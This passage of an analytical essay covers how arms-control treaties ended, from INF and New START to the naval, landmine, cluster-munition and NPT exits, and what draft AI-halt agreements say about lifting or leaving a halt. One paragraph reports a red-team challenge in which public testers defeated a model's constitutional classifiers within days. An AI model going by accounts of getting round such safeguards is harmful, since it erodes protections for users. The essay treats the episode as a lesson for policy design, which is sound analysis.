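The moratorium meant less as both sides acquired missiles it covered. In April 2024 the US Army sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. That July the United States and Germany announced plans to station American missiles in Germany from 2026. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said the country no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. In December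 2025 Belarus said that Oreshnik missiles had arrived on its territory.

### New START

New START, signed in 2010 and in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The warhead limit was somewhat looser than it looks, because each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. Either side could conduct 18 short-notice inspections a year. The treaty ran for ten years, and the parties could extend it by up to five. A party could leave on three months' notice under a supreme-interests clause.

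Both governments reported that they had met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, but Russia disputed the American figures. The United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers so that they could no longer fire nuclear weapons, and had stopped counting them. According to Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), Russia argued that the conversions were invalid and that the United States was therefore 101 over the limit, mostly because of 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers.

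The extension of New START nearly failed. In 2020 the first Trump administration offered only one year, and only if Russia also froze its total number of warheads. Russia agreed in principle to the freeze but refused the inspections that Washington wanted. President Biden took office in January 2021 and proposed the full five years on his second day. The extension took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired.

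The two sides had already paused inspections in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to resume them in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused. In January 2023 the State Department reported that it could not certify Russia's compliance, although it thought Russia had probably stayed under the warhead limit.

On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States sought Russia's "strategic defeat". Russia also cited American violations. It stopped sharing data and attending meetings, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia had also suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007, and it finally left that treaty in 2023.

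The State Department called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid because the treaty had no provision for it. That argument is incomplete, since the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a bilateral treaty if the other party commits a material breach. But a dispute over converted launchers was a weak basis for claiming a material breach, especially five years after the conversions. The United States then withheld its own data too. In its last three years, the treaty still limited both arsenals, but neither side could properly check the other's compliance.

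### Expiry and its aftermath

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump never committed to this. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports that on the day the treaty ended, he wrote that it was badly negotiated and "being grossly violated", and that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The day before, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that real arms control now had to include China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

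Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover. He added that an extension would not have served the United States even if it had been legally possible. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's security council, replied that there would never be a treaty on American terms. Russia wanted any wider treaty to include Britain and France.

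China had little reason to join. Experts estimate that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed, and that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. Equal limits at a lower level would require deep American and Russian cuts, while limits at current levels would make China's inferiority permanent.

On the day New START expired, the two governments agreed to resume a high-level dialogue between their armed forces. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future deal. Little seems to have come of those discussions. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the lapse on Washington's readiness to use what he called its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to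 Maintain Nuclear Capability*, 2026). He apparently meant stored warheads that the United States could load back onto its missiles. In August, when the six months were over, Черненко reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue in the current conditions.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no talks on limits and, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China's position may have changed, because Xi did not repeat its usual condition that deep American and Russian cuts come before any discussion of arms control. But that morning Trump had told an interviewer that China was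 asking the United States to give up 2,000 weapons, which he found hard to do.

### What the treaties achieved

Of the three treaties, the INF Treaty changed the most. It removed modern missiles that both sides valued, and for more than two decades neither side had ground-launched missiles of the banned range in Europe. Its effects also outlasted it. The United States had destroyed its missiles and closed the production lines, so it needed almost five years after the treaty ended to send a new launcher abroad.

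According to Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, New START and the agreements before it reduced deployed warheads from about 12,000 on each side at the height of the Cold War to 1,550. New START accounts for only the last part of that decline, since the 2002 treaty had already set a ceiling of 2,200. Its larger contribution may have been the information the parties exchanged. They sent more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces, so each had less need to plan for the worst. Most of that benefit ended in 2023, three years before the limits on warheads ended.

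The ABM Treaty's effect is harder to measure. Neither superpower built a national missile defence for thirty years, but the technology was poor, and the United States gave up even the one site it was allowed. The treaty also didn't stop offensive forces from growing. Both sides added warheads to their missiles, and each still had more than 10,000 warheads deployed in 1990. The arms race might have been worse if each side had also been trying to overwhelm the other's defences, but nobody can show how much worse.

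The Congressional Research Service observes that Cold War agreements rarely made either side change its planned forces much. This fits the argument that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. The INF Treaty is the clearest exception of the three and lasted the longest.

### Could the treaties have been saved?

On one reading, the treaties ended because the balance of interests behind them had shifted, regardless of what their exit clauses required. In 2001 the United States was far stronger than Russia and worried more about North Korea than about Moscow. By 2018 China had the world's largest force of the missiles that the INF Treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. Administrations of both American parties also put pressure on the treaties. Clinton tried to loosen the ABM Treaty before Bush withdrew from it, and the Obama administration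 was the first to accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty.

No later president revived either treaty, but this does not show that they thought the exits were wise, because a new treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate and Russia's agreement.

The other reading gives more weight to particular leaders and to uncorrected violations. A change of US president led to New START's extension in 2021, two days before it would have expired. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted years, then ended quickly once Gorbachev's government was willing to admit the violation.

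The second reading is most convincing for the ABM Treaty. Russia had asked for specific amendments, and by 2017 the United States had deployed only 44 long-range interceptors on land, fewer than half the number the treaty had allowed at a single site. Amendments on location and testing might have permitted that system, though it would have been harder to negotiate amendments for American defences on ships, which the treaty also restricted. An amended treaty might have lasted years longer. But the missile shield that Trump ordered in 2025, which is to include interceptors in space, would have violated it unless Russia had agreed to a much larger change.

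The INF Treaty was harder to save. Russia would have had to scrap a missile it had spent a decade developing, and the United States would have had to keep accepting a limit that did not apply to China. Russia's violation gave the United States its legal and diplomatic grounds for leaving and persuaded its allies to support the withdrawal. But the United States first sent its new missiles to the Philippines, within reach of China and far from Russia. That suggests the rivalry with China mattered more than the United States indicated in its official withdrawal notice, although it could also find a willing host more easily in the Philippines than in Europe.

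The wording of New START affected how it ended. The parties had used the only extension it allowed, so the limits expired without either side having to decide to leave. To leave a treaty of unlimited duration, Trump would have had to give notice, state his reasons and wait three months. He might well have done so, since he had done much the same with the INF and Open Skies treaties. But his second administration kept to the limits for its first year, and a president who is content to let a treaty lapse may not go through the steps of ending one. The United States could still have prolonged the limits informally, for at most a year, by accepting Putin's offer. This required neither inspections nor a Senate vote, but each side would have had to rely on its own intelligence about the other.

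## Whether one state's exit leads others to leave

A multilateral treaty, unlike a bilateral one, can survive a member's departure, but people often fear that the first departure will lead others to leave. The record is mixed. No other state followed North Korea out of the NPT, and the whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure. But five European states left the landmine ban within two months of one another, and the naval limits of 1922 ended for all five parties after Japan alone gave notice.

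A state may follow another out of a treaty because the first is now free to arm against it, or because the first has shown that the criticism is bearable. But exits that come close together may instead share a cause. The treaty may have turned out badly for several members, as Helfer suggests, or both states may be reacting to the same outside event, in which case the second would have left even if the first had stayed.

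Small differences between governments can also change how many of them leave. Suppose a treaty has five members. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one other has left, the third once two have, and so on. All five then leave in turn. But if the second member waits for two departures, only the first leaves. Governments rarely reveal such thresholds in advance, and may not know their own.

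### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 (text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, on ibiblio). The treaty capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

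Japan thus accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty* says Isoroku Yamamoto, later Japan's most famous admiral, believed that without limits the United States could outbuild Japan by more than five to three. Other Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start.

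The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in building cruisers of the largest permitted size, 10,000 tons. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap by capping American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those caps.

Under Article XXIII, the Washington treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936, and any one power could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the UK Parliament treaty record shows it taking effect on 31 December 1936, the earliest possible date. Most of the 1930 treaty was due to expire that day anyway.

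In a note delivered with the notice, Japan's ambassador said Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels" (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). A newspaper report of the time said Japan offered to scrap half its navy if it, Britain and the United States all accepted the same upper limit (Papers Past, *Japan to Act*). Equal limits would have given Japan the strongest fleet in its own region, because Britain and the United States had to divide their ships among several oceans.

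Not all of the other parties wanted to keep the treaty. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), acknowledged that any nation may decline to renew a treaty, and expressed "genuine regret". The French attitude, according to Papers Past's *Full Security*, was "so much the better".

The treaty required all five powers to confer within a year of the notice. They met in London in December 1935, and Japan walked out the next month when the others refused it naval equality. In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement meant to run until the end of 1942. It limited the size and guns of individual ships but no longer capped whole fleets. Italy did not join until 1938.

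A building race followed. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits ended. That November Japan began the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons. The 1936 treaty allowed its members to exceed its limits if outsiders did, and in 1938 they raised the maximum battleship size to 45,000 tons because they suspected that Japan was doing so. In 1940 the US Congress authorized an expansion of its navy by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

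Japan's exit did not cause all of this. France and Italy had begun new battleships before 1935, using tonnage the treaty still allowed them, and Germany, which had never joined, was rearming. Japan's notice also ended the treaty for the other powers, so they never got to choose whether to stay. The United States and Britain tried to save part of it, which suggests that they preferred to keep some limits. But both measured their fleets against Japan's, so they probably could not have kept to the old totals for long while Japan built freely.

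### The landmine exits of 2025 and 2026

The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer. Russia, China and the United States never joined. No member had left before 2025.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban treaty (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025). They said their security situation had "fundamentally deteriorated" since they ratified it (Semafor, *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat*, 2025). About two weeks later, Finland's government decided to leave too. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). After the required six months, the Baltic exits took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January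 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

All five gave Russia as their reason. Russia was already outside the convention when they joined, so its absence alone cannot explain why they left. By the time they left, they saw more danger from Russia and placed more military value on mines. Delval and Rogers (2026), researchers at an Estonian defence institute, describe how Russian forces in Ukraine built a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with dense minefields, that helped blunt Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

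The convention's exit clause also encouraged them to leave early. If a state is in an armed conflict when its six months' notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends. Delval and Rogers argue that the five left while they could still do so lawfully. The drafters wanted to keep members from abandoning the ban in wartime, when it matters most, but the clause gave a state that feared invasion a reason to leave in peacetime. The Washington treaty instead let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended, and the other powers could then do the same if they could not agree on changes to the treaty.

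Ukraine had waited too long to withdraw from the Mine Ban Convention. In July 2025 it announced instead that it would "suspend the operation" of the convention during its war with Russia. Its foreign ministry argued that nobody could have foreseen such circumstances when Ukraine joined, which resembles the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental change. Delval and Rogers find this argument hard to defend, because the Mine Ban Convention exists to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the other parties declared in December 2025 that the convention does not allow suspension. *Landmines* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including some that drones can drop. The other parties consider Ukraine still a member and in breach.

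The joint announcement suggests that the departing states influenced one another. By acting together they shared the criticism, and Finland could see that four neighbours were leaving before it decided. But the exits did not spread beyond Russia's neighbourhood, and Norway, which borders Russia, stayed. No sixth state had left by early December 2026. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during a conflict on its own territory, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The convention had 166 members before the exits took effect and now has 162, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

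The remaining members responded mildly. Their joint report expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada, whose capital gave the convention its popular name, regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia for them. Canada leads NATO's forces in Latvia, one of the states that were leaving, so it had little wish to punish that country.

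At least two of the departing states are rearming quickly. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish production could begin by the end of 2026, less than a year after Poland's exit, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The Baltic states plan to lay mines only if fighting breaks out.

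### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already acted alone in leaving another weapons ban, the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. These are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter many small explosives over a wide area. In September 2023 Lithuania joined other members in condemning "any use of cluster munitions by any actor", as Just Security points out, but in July 2024 its parliament voted to leave. The exit took effect on 6 March 2025. The Red Cross (ICRC) called it unprecedented, because no state had ever left a global humanitarian treaty.

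At least 47 countries condemned the exit, according to a second report by Human Rights Watch (2025). The aid group Humanity & Inclusion warned that the exit might encourage other states to reconsider humanitarian disarmament treaties. No other state has left the cluster munitions convention since. Its membership, including states that have signed but not ratified, rose from 123 in 2025 to 124 in September 2026.

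This is weaker evidence against a run of exits than it seems, because the states most likely to share Lithuania's reasoning (Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland) had never joined the convention and so could not leave it. Twelve days after Lithuania's exit took effect, its government and three of those neighbours announced that they wanted to leave the landmine ban. They may have concluded from Lithuania's experience that condemnation did little harm. But fear of Russia is enough to explain both decisions, so the timing does not show how much Lithuania's example contributed.

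### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 12 March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to leave the NPT under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. The International Atomic Energy Agency had demanded access to two sites that might have revealed undeclared plutonium. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the exit would have taken effect.

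On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had used up all but one day of its notice in 1993. If the suspension had cancelled that notice, however, North Korea needed to give a new one and would have remained a member until April. It also had to explain what extraordinary events justified its exit, and it cited American hostility and a resolution by the Agency. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that many members do not recognize the withdrawal, and that some, including the United States, consider North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

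No state other than North Korea has left the NPT. South Korea and Japan had the most reason to follow, since North Korea's weapons threaten them directly. Both have advanced nuclear industries, and Japan holds tonnes of separated plutonium. But the United States has promised to defend both, if necessary with nuclear weapons, and has long opposed either country acquiring its own. They would also risk losing imported nuclear fuel and technology if they left, and each would have to worry that its exit might lead the other to leave.

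North Korea's exit was not an attractive example either. Helfer cites the country's isolation as a possible result of leaving a treaty, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006 and later made them severe. But North Korea did get the weapons, and no foreign power has attacked it since. A government that cared most about deterring an invasion might conclude that leaving was worth the isolation and sanctions.

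Iran has threatened to leave the treaty more openly than any other member. In June 2025, days after Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the Iranian foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to withdraw. An Iranian exit might be more likely than North Korea's to lead others to leave. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would quickly do the same, and Saudi Arabia has no American security guarantee as firm as Japan's. In South Korea, polls have repeatedly found that around 70% of people favour a national nuclear arsenal, but no government there has moved to leave the treaty.

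### What separates a lone exit from a group exit

The four cases differ in several ways that could explain why some exits had followers.

| Exit | Threat to remaining members | Shared outside rival | Substitute for the treaty | Time to build the weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, naval limits (notice 1934) | Direct | None common to all five | A weaker treaty without Japan | Several years per battleship | Old limits ended for all |
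| Five states, landmines (2025) | None | Russia | NATO membership | About one to two years | Five of 166 left |
| Lithuania, cluster munitions (2024) | None | Russia, but most neighbours had never joined | NATO membership | Unclear | Nobody followed |
| North Korea, NPT (2003) | Direct, to South Korea and Japan | None | American guarantees and sanctions | Years for most members | Nobody followed |

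A direct threat from the departing state does not by itself make others leave. North Korea threatened South Korea and Japan when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but they could rely on a much stronger ally and stayed in. The United States and Britain had no such protector when Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, and could answer Japanese battleships only with their own. The NATO members' suspension of the CFE Treaty resembles the naval case, because Russia, which had just left, was the state they most feared.

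Several members left the landmine ban because they feared the same country, which was not bound by it. Members farther away did not share that fear and stayed. The number of members that leave a treaty together may therefore depend on how many of them an outside rival threatens. If the rival threatened most members, the whole treaty could fail even if no member had broken it.

States may also leave together because they want the same freedom to act aggressively. Germany, Italy, Japan and several others left the League of Nations in the decade before the Second World War, and so escaped even the mild sanctions it had tried to impose. Helfer notes that these departures help explain why the United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause. But the League was a general organization, and its members had more reasons to leave than members of a single weapons ban would.

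Security guarantees replace some weapons better than others. An American promise of nuclear retaliation does much of what a Japanese or South Korean bomb would do. All five states that left the landmine ban belong to NATO, but the alliance was a poor substitute for mines because they wanted mines to slow an invasion until their allies could arrive. NATO membership may also have made leaving safer, because other members were unlikely to punish states they had promised to defend.

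The ability to rebuild a banned weapon quickly can make states either more or less likely to follow another out of a treaty. If a state can produce the weapon within months, leaving gives it an advantage sooner. But the remaining members can also wait, since they could catch up quickly if they later needed the weapon. Members of the landmine convention did not have that option, because they could not leave during a war. When a weapon takes years to build, as battleships did, members have to respond to early signs of a rival's programme.

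These comparisons rest on only four cases, while the four features in the table could combine in sixteen ways even if each had only two possible values. Several members chose to leave only in the landmine case, and those five made almost a single decision. The cases are also not independent, since Lithuania appears in two of them and Russia's invasion of Ukraine contributed to both. They also leave out restrictions that members nearly abandoned but then kept, which might help explain why members stay.

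It is also too early to learn much from the recent cases. No state has followed North Korea's exit in more than twenty years, while its neighbours' governments have changed and its arsenal has grown. The landmine exits took effect less than a year ago. Governments considering whether to follow may still be waiting to see how other states treat Poland and Finland once the new mines are in their arsenals.

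## What draft AI agreements say about ending a halt

The states that left the landmine convention were free to make mines once their notice period ended, but the most detailed draft agreement for an AI halt would require a departing state to give up its AI chips before it left. Even after it left, other governments could attack its data centres if it tried to build more capable systems.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out this draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably lead to catastrophe if built with present methods. The agreement revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

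Finke offers recommendations rather than a treaty text. They assume a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and address when to raise it. Others had already proposed such caps. In 2023, for example, Miotti and Wasil suggested a treaty with a global cap. Finke observes that early work naturally focused on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end.

| | Book's draft | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
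|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Who may relax the limits | A majority of a 15-member council | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | All parties, or a chosen group of them |
| Relaxation condition | None in the articles | None in the articles, but examples in the commentary | A new organization proposes conditions during the first five years |
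| Withdrawal | Supreme-interests clause, 12 months' notice | Supreme-interests clause, 12 months' notice | Extraordinary events, four months' notice |
| Consequences of leaving | Loss of AI chips, continued exposure to force | Loss of AI chips, continued exposure to force | None specified |

### Who could raise the limits

MIRI's draft bans new training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded that limit. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

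An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (May 2026) says they may remain the only ones. A technical body can change the training limit, but either council member can veto the change. An amendment to the articles takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Other parties may recommend amendments but have no vote, and the text seems to bind them to whatever the council adopts. Under the default rules of treaty law, by contrast, an amendment does not bind a state that declines it.

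Lifting the halt would therefore require just two governments to agree. If each had an independent 95% chance of agreeing that the danger had passed, both would agree about 90% of the time. With five council members, all five would agree about 77% of the time.

The book's draft makes the training limit easier to raise than MIRI's revision does, but the articles harder to amend. A majority of the council can change the limit, and no member has a veto. The council's 15 seats go to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the limit, even if the United States and China both object. Every party must accept a change to the articles, except that an amendment the council recommends passes if no party rejects it within 90 days.

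Both versions let the head of the technical body change the limit immediately if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The head would mostly use this power to tighten the limit, but under MIRI's revision either council member could restore the old limit by withholding approval.

A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit could match one that today needs 243 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, and lets the technical body lower the limit if progress continues anyway. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, the council would have to keep acting just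 to preserve the halt.

The articles contain no relaxation condition. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some that governments might adopt:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
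- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

The draft leaves the details open and adds that leaders might also require solutions to unemployment or concentrated power before ending the halt. Each added requirement gives a reluctant council member another reason to keep the halt. All parties could attend review conferences every three years, but only the council could act on the conferences' conclusions.

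MIRI's researchers want the agreement to be able to last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

### Could a state use the right to leave?

MIRI's draft lets any party withdraw under a supreme-interests clause like those in older arms control treaties. During the 12-month notice period, the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI. It must permanently disable its chip-making equipment and large chip clusters, or send them abroad to a place the council approves. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover practically every commercial AI data centre. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find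 such duties in the withdrawal clauses of earlier treaties.

Once the state has left, any party may still take "protective actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The draft treats force as a last resort, requires it to be proportionate and rules out annexation. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Parties also promise not to retaliate against measured protective actions, but a state that has left is no longer bound by that promise.

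Few states could use this exit for the usual reasons governments leave arms limits. A government that suspects a rival of secretly building superintelligence, or that thinks the danger has passed, would want to restart its own programme, but by leaving it would lose the chips it needs. Leaving would end routine inspections and the duty to restrict researchers. But a former member that trained above the limits without authorization would risk an attack, because the draft treats such training as aimed at superintelligence. A state with no large clusters would neither lose nor gain much by leaving.

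The two founders are in a stronger position because each could use its council seat to reject every proposed custodian for its chips, although the draft would then require that founder to disable them. The draft also doesn't require a party to give up its chips before withdrawing. A great power could apparently give notice, keep its chips in breach of the agreement and leave a year later, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to attack it.

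The difficulty of leaving also affects whether the halt can be lifted. In other treaties, a frustrated member can threaten to leave unless the rest relax the rules. Most members of this agreement could not credibly make that threat, so they would have little influence over the United States and China.

States might refuse to join on these terms, as the United States refused to accept an Antarctic mining ban without a way out. The draft is meant to make staying out as unattractive as leaving. Only parties may own or operate AI hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state that never joined should have no better access to chips than one that left. This might persuade smaller states once the two leading powers have joined, but it gives those powers no reason to join. One of the drafters, who said the team has no particular expertise in this area, had little confidence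 in the withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate them at length.

Scher and colleagues chose these barriers partly because one state's departure might lead others to leave and race. They also mention stronger barriers that they left out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several governments. Or states could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

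### Seven types of relaxation condition

Finke looked at nine earlier treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the two agreements on the ozone layer. None has specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

The sample omits two treaties that come closer to having such criteria. The Madrid Protocol keeps its ban on Antarctic mining until binding rules for mining are in force, and the parties to the Central Arctic fisheries agreement are to use joint research to decide whether fishing could begin. But both cover activities that had not yet started, so they are limited precedents for restricting a thriving industry.

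Finke grades seven ways of ending or relaxing a halt by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the risks have been dealt with, even if companies try to meet it only on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it from being met. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can tell that the condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much sovereignty states keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

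| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A jointly run development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
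| Preparedness for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the condition to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgment, and some are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no relaxation condition as low in the discussion but medium in the table of grades. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI. A government that feared AI less might put sovereignty first.

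A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, but it isn't tied to the level of danger. Developers who expected the halt to end on schedule could prepare for a burst of work immediately afterward. Everyone with a stake in the renewal would also know when to lobby.

A halt that ends once AI causes few incidents could end too early, because systems below the limit might be harmless even if more powerful ones would not be. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause incidents on purpose. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

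A jointly run development project would reduce competition between companies and countries. But if the halt could end only once a particular state joined the project, that state could keep the halt in place by refusing. The project would also need a separate test of when its own work was safe to continue.

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type that Finke grades high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the halt, but governments might weigh the risks differently from the council and be reluctant to let its estimate decide the matter. They could instead ask the council to judge narrower questions, such as whether someone has built a useful AI system with mathematical guarantees of safety, or one whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Finke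 considers none of these tests sufficient by itself.

A narrow condition for relaxing a halt could mislead governments, as a recent test of safeguards shows. Developers invited testers to defeat constitutional classifiers, a defence against prompts that make a model produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours of work, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions, although many got some. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had agreed to raise the limit once a first trial ended with nobody succeeding on all ten, they would have relaxed the halt because of a defence that soon failed.

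### Finke's five-year term

Finke recommends starting the halt and settling the conditions for ending it later, because nobody can yet say what adequate preparedness would require. The halt would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties accepted the conditions, the organization would judge when each had been met, and the compute limit could rise in steps. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

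This borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research and left binding limits to a protocol two years later. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, Finke would instead apply the limits from the start and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later.

Deadlock would probably end Finke's halt but prolong MIRI's. Finke's paper assumes that China and every NATO member sign, which would be 33 states at NATO's present size. Under a unanimity rule, any one of them could let the halt lapse by refusing to extend it. If each had an independent 95% chance of supporting an extension, the chance that all of them would support it would be only about 18%, though the real chance could well be higher. Finke suggests that a designated group of signatories could decide instead. If that group consisted of the United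 States and China, the chance would rise to about 90%.

### How much notice to give

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country that never joined the agreement, and was previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would want to resume development in time to stay ahead. Finke assumes that the limit roughly matches what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale centre takes 12 months, but one leading facility took about four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This would be at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.

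This reasoning sets a maximum notice period, because a member that had to wait longer might fall behind the outsider. The game theory discussed earlier implies that notice should also last long enough for the remaining members to respond to the one that leaves. Four months meets both requirements only if the remaining members can get ready that quickly, which they might, because they would still have their own chips and data centres.

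The figure also depends on how high the limit is. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. If larger clusters were equally efficient, 1,600 could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 in the same time. Those chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and need only a tiny fraction of a gigawatt. An outsider that obtained them could probably set them up in much less than four months, so by Finke's reasoning the notice period should be shorter under MIRI's limit. Finke does warn that construction would be faster if the agreement restricted smaller data centres. MIRI's 12-month period is instead meant to give inspectors time to remove the departing state's hardware.

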